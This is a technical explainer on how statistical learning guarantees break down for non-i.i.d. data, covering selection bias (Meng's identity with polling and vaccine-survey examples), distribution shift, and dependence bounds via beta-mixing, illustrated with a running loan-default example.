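# Limits of statistical learning for large-scale prediction when data are not independent and identically distributed

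## What do standard learning guarantees promise, and where do they use the i.i.d. assumption?

Statistical learning means fitting a prediction rule to past examples and then using it on new cases. Lenders use it to predict defaults, and post offices use it to read handwritten addresses. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when this works. The theory began in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis among its founders. Its central results guarantee that, given enough examples, a rule's error rate on past data will very probably be close to its error rate on future data.

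Nearly all of these guarantees assume that each example, and each future case, is an independent draw from a single fixed probability distribution. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Independence means that no observation carries information about the others. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded. Very large datasets often are not i.i.d., because nobody sampled them at random, their entries depend on one another, and the world they describe keeps changing. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on which part of the assumption fails, and the proof shows where each part is used.

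### Loss, risk and the class of predictors

Suppose a lender wants to predict from an application whether the borrower will default. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses data of this kind, covering about 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018, roughly a fifth of which ended in default. Each example is a pair (x, y). The features x are what the lender knows about the applicant, such as income, and the label y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. A predictor h is any rule that turns x into a guess about y.

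A loss function assigns each guess a number that measures how bad it is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. In practice, different errors are rarely equally bad. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm: a missed fire can destroy a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the call-out. The guarantee below applies to any loss with a known finite range, since such a loss can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

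The risk of h, written R(h), is its average loss over the distribution P that produces applicants and their outcomes. The lender cannot compute R(h) because P is unknown, but can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss on the n loans in hand. The rule "nobody defaults" has an empirical risk of about 0.20 on the data above, since it is wrong about every defaulter and no one else. The difference between R(h) and R̂(h) is the generalisation gap, and a guarantee is a bound on that gap.

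A lender that knew P would not need to learn from data, because it could write down the best possible rule, which is to predict default whenever the probability of default given x is at least one half (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). Even this rule makes mistakes, because two applicants with the same x can have different outcomes. Classical statisticians usually assume that P belongs to a particular family of distributions. Statistical learning theory places no restriction on the shape of P, a stance that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes as fully agnostic. Its guarantees therefore depend entirely on the assumption about how data are drawn from P.

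The lender chooses its rule from a limited set called a hypothesis class, say 1,000 candidate scorecards. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the scorecard with the lowest empirical risk.

### From one predictor to a thousand

Suppose the lender fixed a single scorecard h before looking at any data. Let Zᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, be its loss on loan i. The average of the n losses is the empirical risk R̂(h). If the loans are i.i.d., the Zᵢ are independent and each has expectation R(h), so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average is far from R(h). Let D be the sum of the deviations R(h) − Zᵢ. The empirical risk understates R(h) by at least ε exactly when D ≥ nε, and Seldin's proof bounds the probability of that event as follows.

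1. For any λ > 0, D ≥ nε is the same event as e^(λD) ≥ e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. So the probability is at most E[e^(λD)] / e^(λnε).
2. The quantity e^(λD) is a product of n factors, one for each loan. Because the loans are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations.
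3. Hoeffding's lemma caps each of those expectations at e^(λ²/8), since each Zᵢ has a range of length 1. The product is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8).
4. Together these give a probability of at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and leaves e^(−2nε²).

The same argument with the signs reversed covers an empirical risk that is too high. Adding the two cases gives

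P( |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 loans and 95% confidence, ε comes to 0.0136.

That figure does not yet apply to the lender, who looked at the data before choosing. The winning scorecard won partly on merit and partly on luck. If each of 1,000 candidates has up to a 5% chance of straying by more than 0.0136, then as many as 50 of them can be expected to do so, and minimisation favours the ones that strayed in the flattering direction. The repair is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. For M candidates the sum is 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound:

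ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class has a risk within ε of its empirical risk, including whichever one the lender selects. For M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 10.6 and ε is about 0.023. A scorecard that was wrong on 15% of the past loans then has a risk between 12.7% and 17.3%. With a million loans, ε falls to about 0.0023, so a hundred times the data makes the bound ten times tighter. With a million scorecards instead of a thousand, on 10,000 loans, ε rises only from 0.023 to 0.030, because M is inside a logarithm. The selected scorecard's empirical risk is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, and each of these empirical risks is within ε of the true risk, so the selected scorecard's true risk is at most 2ε higher than the best candidate's.

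A thousand is an artificial number, though. A scorecard that adds up weighted features and flags the applicant when the total crosses a threshold can have any real numbers as weights, so the class is infinite and ln(2M/δ) is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by counting behaviours instead of predictors. Two scorecards that flag the same applicants are indistinguishable on the data, so what matters is how many different patterns of flags the class can produce on n loans. A class shatters a set of k points if it can produce all 2^k patterns on them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. When d is finite, the number of patterns never exceeds n^d + 1, which is far below 2^n for large n, and Seldin's version of the resulting bound is

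ε = √( 8 ln( 2((2n)^d + 1)/δ ) / n ).

Rules that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold have d = 11. Here ε is much larger than before, about 0.30 for 10,000 loans and 0.036 for a million. A margin of 0.30 is larger than the error rate of the rule "nobody defaults".

### Where each assumption enters

Much of this derivation does not use the i.i.d. assumption. Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative quantity, and Hoeffding's lemma holds for any single variable with a known range. The union bound holds even for dependent events, so it applies here although the lender scores all 1,000 candidates on the same loans.

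The proof uses independence at step 2 to multiply the exponential moments. Seldin warns that the proof fails without it, and that the average of some dependent variables never converges to its expectation. As an extreme example, suppose all the borrowers work for one employer, which fails with probability one half, and they all default if it does. The losses of the rule "nobody defaults" are then n copies of one coin toss. E[e^(λD)] no longer splits into n factors, and the lemma, applied to a single variable with a range of length n, gives only e^(n²λ²/8). Minimising over λ now leaves e^(−2ε²). The exponent no longer depends on n, and a million such loans have an effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy) of one.

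Hoeffding showed that the same bound holds for the average over a finite loan book when an auditor draws loans without replacement, even though the draws depend on one another. A run of bad loans leaves fewer bad ones to draw, so the sample average tends to move back towards the book's average.

The argument uses identical distribution before step 1, in the claim that every Zᵢ has the same expectation R(h). Hoeffding's inequality does not need this. If the losses are independent but come from different distributions, their average still concentrates, but around the mean of their n risks. Suppose a scorecard errs on 10% of loans in calm years and on 30% in a recession, and half the data come from each. The empirical risk will concentrate around 20%, which is not the scorecard's risk in either period.

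Future borrowers appear nowhere in the four steps. They come in through the definition of R(h) as an average over P, and the lender has a use for that average only if next year's applicants also come from P. Many statements of the theory leave this premise implicit. Seldin spells it out, and adds that when new data come from elsewhere the empirical estimates "clearly do not represent the quantity we are interested in". More training data cannot help here. If R′(h) is the risk on future cases, then

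|R′(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ |R′(h) − R(h)| + ε,

and a larger n shrinks only the ε. Let the default rate rise from 20% to 25%, and the rule "nobody defaults" gets worse by 0.05, more than twenty times the 0.0023 that a million loans seemed to secure. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), whose proofs use i.i.d. sampling to get bounds of this type, treats them outside i.i.d. data as "baseline guarantees rather than direct deployment guarantees". That seems the right way to read them.

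The guarantee also requires the analyst to settle the list of candidates before anyone sees the data. Seldin points out that research groups collectively break this condition when many of them try methods on one public dataset and publish the best results. The true M is then the number of predictors that all the groups tried, which nobody has counted.

### Stationarity and exchangeability

Theorists who want to keep a probabilistic model without assuming i.i.d. data usually adopt one of two weaker conditions. One is stationarity, which means that a sequence's joint statistics do not change when time is shifted. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines it as the condition that, for any m, the joint distribution of observations i through i + m does not depend on i. Monthly default rates can be stationary if they fluctuate around a steady long-run level, even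 when one bad month makes another more likely, but not if they have a trend. Stationary observations are therefore identically distributed but need not be independent. If the sequence is also ergodic, meaning that averages over a single run approach the true averages as the run gets longer, then empirical risk converges to risk. But ergodicity does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence, so this result cannot replace the formula for ε.

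A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. A file of loans sorted by date is usually not exchangeable, because loans made at about the same time face more similar economic conditions than loans made far apart in time.

Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d., but a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that the two are closely related. Every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then made i.i.d. draws from it. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) states this as a recipe for building such sequences. In the example of the failing employer, a coin toss picks the distribution, either "everyone defaults" or "everyone repays", and all the loans then follow it. Once the distribution has been picked, the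 finite-class bound applies in full, around the risk under that distribution. The data cannot reveal what would have happened under a different pick. The theorem needs an infinite sequence, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that it fails in general for finite ones. For example, two draws without replacement from the set {−1, +1} are exchangeable, but each is always the opposite of the other, which no mixture of i.i.d. draws can reproduce. The basic form of conformal prediction, a method for attaching reliable error margins to predictions, requires only exchangeability.

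### Three ways for the distribution to shift

When the premise about future cases fails, the training data and the cases predicted have different distributions. This difference is called distribution shift, or drift when it unfolds over time. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) classified types of shift by splitting the joint distribution of x and y into two factors and asking which of them changes.

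| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More self-employed people apply; each type of applicant is as likely to default as before |
| Label shift (or prior probability shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) | Defaults double, but defaulters look the way defaulters always did |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x), in the strict definition | The same people apply, but higher living costs make a given income less adequate |

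Covariate shift can raise a scorecard's risk even when borrowers' behaviour does not change. If the scorecard errs on 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of the self-employed, its risk is 0.14 with an 80–20 mix of the two groups and 0.20 with a 50–50 mix. Label shift is more awkward than the table suggests, because by Bayes' rule a change in P(y) with P(x given y) fixed normally changes P(y given x) as well. An applicant profile with a 30% chance of default when the overall rate is 20% has a 53% chance when the overall rate is 40%, so the best prediction changes from repayment to default. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separated the two categories by causal direction, assigning covariate shift to problems where x causes y, as with card fraud, and label shift to problems where y causes x, as a disease causes symptoms. Loan default does not fit cleanly into either category.

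Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another, including one in which P(y given x) changes. The vocabulary has since settled. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, cover very different subjects but both use this three-way division. Real data may not fit it, because more than one kind of shift can occur at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors change together as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Rahman and Tabassum, who studied a decade of real loans, allowed for all three kinds occurring together and listed economic cycles, regulation and demographic change among the reasons.

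### How special is the assumption?

*Lecture notes* (2026), written for a course on the theory of learning, describes the i.i.d. assumption as reasonable because it amounts to working with a clean dataset. For a collection of cat and dog pictures, a curator would remove any pictures of toads and any duplicates. That is fair for cats and dogs, but it is less clear what a curator could remove from a file of loans to make those from 2008 resemble those from 2015. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf are more cautious, accepting independence for handwritten digits from many different writers but rejecting it for drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which few compounds are worth testing. Lending resembles drug discovery, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

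In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), a review of a philosophy book built on Vapnik's work, the statistician Glenn Shafer wrote that the theory "makes a very special assumption" and that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work is a tiny part of what has been written on probability and prediction. Leibniz raised a similar doubt when the mathematics was new. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli told him that if the young person had outlived the old one in 1,000 recorded pairs and the reverse had happened in 500, one could safely put the odds of the young person living longer at two to one. Leibniz answered that new diseases keep appearing, and that no number of recorded deaths limits what nature may do next. According to Shafer, probability theorists spent much of the twentieth century moving beyond repeated draws from one distribution to processes whose probabilities change over time.

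Shafer also pointed out that the habit of shuffling data hides the problem. The datasets on which researchers compare methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers shuffle them first. Shuffling makes the training and test portions exchangeable with each other, but not with next year's cases. A test score from shuffled data therefore estimates the risk only on the data already collected.

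Shafer suggested that the methods work as often as they do because they rely less on a stable distribution than on a stable relation between x and y, so they can cope with a good deal of covariate shift. In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) defended the basic theory as a starting point. They replied that it fits some real tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and works well enough where conditions change slowly. They added that it extends to processes with suitable mixing, where the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows. Harman and Kulkarni thus concede most of Shafer's premise, and the remaining dispute is about how fast conditions change and how quickly dependence fades. The finite-class bound cannot settle it, because the formula contains n, M and δ but no term for either rate.

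## Why can a huge unrepresentative sample be less accurate than a small random one?

The finite-class bound gets tighter as the lender's file grows, provided that the loans in it are random draws. But the file contains only approved loans, just as an opinion survey contains only the answers of people who agreed to reply. Survey statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for this error, which shows how little a large sample does to reduce it.

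### Meng's identity

Take a population of N people and a value G for each of them, say 1 for those who plan to vote for Donald Trump and 0 for the rest. Let S be 1 for each of the n people whose answer is on record and 0 for everyone else. The population average of S is then the share of the population sampled, f = n/N. Because SG is zero for anyone not on record, the sample mean equals the population average of SG divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of G gives

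sample mean − population mean = (average of SG − f × average of G) / f = Cov(S, G) / f.

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(f(1−f)). So

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G in the population and ρ is the correlation between being on record and the value recorded. Meng's name for ρ is the data defect correlation. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any dataset whose recorded values are true, however people came to be in it.

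Random sampling matters because it keeps ρ tiny. In a simple random sample ρ is zero on average and its mean square is 1/(N−1). For the 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that makes its typical size about 0.00005. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing holds ρ down to that level. The effective sample size follows from setting the squared error, ρ²σ²(1−f)/f, equal to σ²/n_eff, the expected squared error of a random sample of n_eff people:

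n_eff ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ².

Meng guessed that all the polls before the 2016 election together reached at most 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, Meng estimated ρ for Trump's supporters at about −0.005. By the formula, the polls were then about as accurate as a random sample of 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400, people. In an evenly split electorate, a difference as small as 0.95% of Trump's voters answering and 1.05% of the others produces this result. The polls then put Trump's support at 47.5% instead of 50%, and 2.5 points is the typical error of a random sample of 400. The textbook margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.07 points.

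Meng called this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Additional answers shrink the confidence interval around a wrong value until it has almost no chance of containing the true one, even though the estimate itself gets no worse.

Collecting more answers in the same way may not help. For an evenly split population, Meng's formula reduces to n_eff ≈ 4(f/Δ)², where Δ is the difference between the two groups' response rates. If pollsters invite ten times as many people and each group is as willing to answer as before, f and Δ both rise tenfold and n_eff stays at 400. Covering most of the population does help. Meng compared an administrative file on 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% and gets replies from 60% of them. The file is more accurate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half the population,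 the factor falls to 13.

### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

Calculating ρ requires the true population mean, which is usually unknown. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose. The ranges in the table allow for a 5% error in the CDC's figures.

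| Survey | Responses | Whom it could reach | Error in May 2021, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 (14–20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | The 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address | 14 (11–17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 (1–7) |

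In April 2021, a week of Delphi–Facebook survey data estimated the national vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. The Household Pulse survey was only as accurate as a random sample less than 1% of its size. The 95% intervals from the Axios–Ipsos poll contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Axios–Ipsos did better mainly because of how it recruited. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. Before weighting, 35% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults. In the Facebook survey, the figure was 19%, and weighting raised it only to 21% because the weights left out education. Less educated adults were less likely to have been vaccinated.

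Weighting explains less of the difference. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate Facebook's scheme, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook overestimated it by 11 points in the same period. The Household Pulse did weight on education and race but was still 14 points off in May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence account for part of the remaining error, because neither big survey weighted on them. Small samples can also be inaccurate, and two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked missed the benchmark too.

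### Levels, changes and rankings

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped to design and run the Facebook survey, objected to an early version of this analysis. The survey was meant to detect local outbreaks and trends, and a constant bias does little harm to a trend. Their paper *Big data, big problems* (2021) estimated by simulation how large a random national sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when the states were hard to tell apart, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. During the spring, the survey's ranking of states moved much closer to the CDC's, even though the rising ρ implied that the data were getting worse. They also objected that the formula has no separate term for untrue answers, so if respondents misreport, a ρ calculated from the total error is no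 longer a correlation between answering and being vaccinated.

In the published version, Bradley and colleagues replied that both big surveys also overestimated how fast uptake rose. A later study, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), suggests that both sides were partly right. It found that a typical week of the US Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the level of vaccination, but as a random sample of about 10,000 for the change since the week before. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 percentage points. Fourteen errors of that size in the same direction add up to about ten points, so a survey can track weekly changes well and still drift far from the truth. In India, the Facebook survey received about 25,000 responses a week, but its estimate of the level was only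 as accurate as a random sample of 2 people and was 39 points too high. A telephone survey of 2,700 people was off by 16 points.

So ρ depends on the quantity being estimated, and the same dataset can have a large ρ for one question and a small one for another. Meng made the same point in the original paper. A large ρ for vaccination therefore doesn't prove that the survey is unreliable for other uses, but those uses still need a separate check before they can be trusted.

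### Correcting for an unknown correlation

ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it has S = 1. One solution is to use the value of ρ from an earlier survey for which the true answer later became known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tried this on a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The survey firm had picked each respondent to resemble a randomly drawn adult, yet ρ for Trump's supporters was −0.0044, or −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. Each state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 27 people. Texas had 4,222 respondents and Wyoming 88, but their effective sizes were 19 and 17. Subtracting the bias implied by the 2016 value of ρ cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This correction used only information available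 before the vote, but it worked because the same kinds of people didn't respond in both elections. Chooi warns that the correlation may change in future.

The usual remedy is weighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily. It removes the bias only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who do not. Very unequal weights also increase the error from chance.

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested a range of corrections for unrepresentative samples. They treated 1.48 million Californian census-survey records as a whole population, so they knew the true share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. They then repeatedly drew samples of about 74,000 records in which the chance of selection depended strongly on income relative to the poverty line. The correction methods could use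 only age, race, sex and area, not this variable. At three strengths of selection, these samples were equivalent to random samples of about 255, 64 and 7 records. The benchmark for every method was a model fitted to a separate random sample of about 7,300 records, which had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points per area.

With the mildest selection, adding the big sample with estimated weights cut that error to about 3.3 points. With the most extreme selection, the same method raised it to about 17 points, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the truth. Under extreme selection, the methods that still improved on the random sample alone used the outcome itself, recorded in both samples, to estimate who was missing. Their error was as low as 4 points. A small random sample can thus make a big biased one useful if it records the quantity of interest, but often it does not, which is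 why researchers turn to the big sample.

### From survey answers to a predictor's loss

Nothing in the algebra requires G to be a survey answer. Let G be the loss of a fixed predictor h on each case in the population it will be used on. The population mean is then the risk R(h), the sample mean is the empirical risk on the test set, and

R̂(h) − R(h) = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ,

with ρ now the correlation between being in the test set and the loss. Suppose 10 million people apply for loans, a scorecard would be wrong about 15% of them, and the lender has outcomes for 1 million. Suppose also that ρ is −0.02, which means that 8.6% of the cases the scorecard gets wrong are in the file and 10.3% of those it gets right. The measured error rate is then 12.9%. The single-predictor bound from the previous section, applied as if the file were random, puts the risk between 12.7% and 13.0% with 95% confidence.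 A random test set of 1,000 applicants would typically be off by 1.1 points, about half the error of the million.

Lenders can measure this bias only by granting some loans that they would normally refuse. Kreditech, a German lender, accepted 1,967 customers without scoring them. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), their default rate was 1.7 times that of customers accepted in the normal way. A model that predicts that nobody defaults would therefore be wrong 1.7 times as often on the unscored customers as on the others. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants and adding them to the training data improved scorecards only modestly. Correcting the evaluation for the bias helped more, and using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

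The distinction between levels and changes in the vaccine surveys also applies to comparing scorecards. To compare two scorecards, a lender needs only the mean difference between their losses, and that difference has its own ρ. If including rejected applicants would raise both scorecards' average losses by the same amount, the lender can still use the biased file to pick the better one. But if one scorecard's advantage lies mostly among the kinds of people the lender rejects, the lender can rank the two wrongly however many loans the file contains.

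Training differs from testing because the identity describes averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A sample can give a badly wrong average default rate and still be enough to learn a good rule, provided that approval depended only on features that the scorecard also uses, so that accepted and rejected applicants with the same features default equally often. This selection is a form of covariate shift, and a flexible enough scorecard can learn the right rule for every kind of applicant that the lender sometimes accepts. Importance weighting, which reweights past cases to resemble future ones, relies on the same condition. If loan officers also acted on impressions that they never recorded, the condition fails, and collecting more accepted loans will not reveal the failure. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) proved that minimising a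 suitably corrected empirical risk can reach learning rates of the same order as with unbiased data, but the proof requires a model of how the selection works.

Size and quality trade off in much the same way as in Meng's formula when buying training data. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) treats the difference between a data source and the target population as random and measures its strength by a number, here written s. If a buyer already has m cases from the source, one more adds about 1/(sm + 1)² to the effective sample size, while a case from the target population adds 1. With s = 0.001, the thousandth case is worth about a quarter of a target case and the nine-thousandth about a hundredth. All m cases together contribute m/(sm + 1), which for this s never exceeds 1,000 however many the buyer collects.

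## How much information is lost when observations depend on one another?

A lender that approved applicants at random would remove the selection bias, but its loans would still depend on the same economy. Borrowers in the same town, or loans made in the same month, tend to do well or badly together. Each new observation partly repeats information from earlier ones, so an average over n of them is less accurate than an average over n independent draws. When all the borrowers worked for one employer, a million loans had an effective sample size of one. For most real data, the effective sample size is between one and n, and for simple series a formula gives it exactly.

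### A million readings worth five thousand

Suppose a sensor records every minute how far the temperature is from its seasonal norm, and each reading is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise:

x_t = φ x_(t−1) + u_t.

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive series. If φ lies between −1 and 1 and the noise terms u_t are i.i.d., the series is stationary in the long run, and readings k steps apart have correlation φ^k. In *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, Zięba (2010) derives the effective sample size by adding up the covariances of all pairs of readings. If σ² is the variance of one reading, the mean of n readings has variance

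(σ²/n) × ( 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) φ^k ), with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent readings it would be σ²/n, so the bracket is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. When n is large, 1 − k/n is close to 1 wherever φ^k still matters, and the geometric series adds up to φ/(1 − φ). The bracket becomes (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which gives

n_eff ≈ n (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

With φ = 0.99, a million readings taken once a minute, over almost two years, carry about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. An analyst who overlooks the dependence will report a standard error 14 times too small.

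Reading the sensor more often does not increase the effective sample size. One reading per second over the same two years yields 60 million readings, but φ rises to about 0.9998 and n_eff stays at 5,000. Zięba shows that for a fixed span of time, the effective size approaches a ceiling equal to the length of the span divided by twice the correlation's decay time, so only a longer record raises the ceiling.

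The effective sample size of 5,000 applies to estimating the mean. An analyst might instead want to predict the next reading from the current one, estimating φ by least squares. For large n, the variance of that estimate is about (1 − φ²)/n, so stronger dependence makes it more accurate. Using the estimate in place of the true φ adds this variance times σ² to the expected squared error of a forecast. Since σ² equals the noise variance σ_u² divided by 1 − φ², the added error is about σ_u²/n, which does not depend on φ. The effective sample size for this forecast is therefore the full million readings.

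### Beta-mixing

Correlation is enough for the mean, but a guarantee for arbitrary predictors needs a measure of dependence that covers every kind of event. The usual choice is the beta-mixing coefficient. For a gap of k steps it is

β(k) = sup_t E[ sup_A | P(A given everything up to time t) − P(A) | ],

where A ranges over all events that concern only observations from time t + k onwards. In words: for each possible past, find the later event whose probability that past changes most, and average the size of the change over all pasts. For i.i.d. data β(k) is zero. A series is beta-mixing if β(k) falls to zero as k grows. The loans to the failing employer's staff are not, because one loan reveals the fate of all the others. Knowing it moves the probability of a later default from one half to 0 or 1, so β(k) is one half at every gap.

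Mixing is exponential if β(k) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ck) for some c > 0, and algebraic if it shrinks only like a power k^(−r). The temperature series mixes exponentially if its noise is Gaussian, with β(k) falling like 0.99^k. Most simple Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one, also mix exponentially. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes effective sample sizes directly from a chain's transition probabilities.

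Suppose a lender models the economy as a two-state Markov chain, in which a calm month is followed by another calm month with probability 0.98 and a recession month by another recession month with probability 0.92. The correlation between months k apart is then 0.90^k, because 0.98 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.90, so the autoregressive formula applies with φ = 0.90. For estimating how often the economy is in recession, 19 months provide as much information as one independent month. Rahman and Tabassum's 1.35 million loans span 144 months, so they provide only as much information on that question as about eight independent months, however many loans each month contains.

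### Cutting the series into blocks

Proofs for i.i.d. data often replace one training example with a fresh one. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) points out that doing this in a dependent series disturbs the surrounding examples. In 1994 the statistician Bin Yu avoided this problem by replacing whole blocks of examples, an idea that goes back to Sergei Bernstein in the 1920s. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) builds on Yu's result. For a finite class of M predictors with losses between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows.

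1. Cut the n observations into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, so that n = 2aμ. The odd-numbered blocks form one group and the even-numbered blocks another. Within each group, a gap of a steps separates neighbouring blocks.
2. The empirical risk is the average of the two groups' empirical risks. If it strays from the risk by ε, at least one group does so too. Stationarity makes this equally likely for both, so it is enough to bound the probability for the odd group and double it.
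3. Replace the odd blocks with μ imaginary blocks that are independent of one another but have the same dependence inside them. Yu proved that this changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a), which is one β(a) for each gap.
4. Average the losses inside each imaginary block. The μ averages are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them.

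With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class then has a risk within

ε = √( ln(4M/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a),

of its empirical risk. Compared with the finite-class bound for i.i.d. data, the number of blocks μ has replaced the number of observations n, and the leftover dependence uses up part of the tolerated failure probability δ. For infinite classes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh replaced the count M with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting predictor in the class can match μ random coin flips. Their bound is

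R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + (Rademacher complexity on μ independent points) + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ).

The analyst has to choose the block length. The table applies the finite-class version to a million readings with β(k) = 0.99^k, 1,000 predictors and δ = 0.05.

| Block length a | Usable blocks μ | Failure probability spent on dependence | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13 (more than 1, so no guarantee) | none |
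| 1,250 | 400 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 0.24 |

A million independent readings would give 0.0023, and 5,000 would give 0.032. Even with a well-chosen block length, blocking therefore loses much more information than the dependence itself removes from the mean. The extra loss comes from step 4, which uses only the fact that a block's average lies between 0 and 1, which is all we would know if the block's 1,250 readings were copies of a single reading.

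Under exponential mixing, the required block length grows only logarithmically with n, so μ grows almost in proportion to n. Algebraic mixing requires longer blocks, which makes μ smaller. If β(k) = 1/k², Mohri and Rostamizadeh's choice of block length for kernel classifiers (a family of flexible decision rules) yields about 2,800 blocks from a million observations. The remaining dependence between blocks limits the confidence level to at most about 64%.

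### How squared loss avoids most of the cost

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, kept the blocks but exchanged Hoeffding's inequality for Bernstein's, which uses the variance of a block as well as its range. For the average of n quantities of size at most b and mean zero, it limits the deviation to

2 √( v ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4ab ln(1/δ) / (3n),

where v is the variance of a block's sum divided by a. If the observations happen to be independent, the sum of a block has a times the variance of one observation, and the block length cancels out of the first term. It survives only in the second, which shrinks like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality would have left it in the leading term.

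Extending this from one average to a whole class of predictors requires several conditions. The data must be stationary and beta-mixing, and the loss must be the squared error. The class must either be convex, so that it contains every weighted average of two of its predictors, or contain the true conditional mean of y given x. It must also be "weakly sub-Gaussian", meaning that a predictor close to the best one on average cannot differ from it enormously on rare inputs. Ziemann and colleagues verified this condition for finite classes, for linear predictors whose features seldom take extreme values, and for bounded, sufficiently smooth functions. The sample size n must also exceed a minimum, called the burn-in, which depends on how quickly the data mix.

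For a class with d parameters, the predictor with the lowest empirical risk then has a mean squared distance from the best predictor of at most a constant times

V (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

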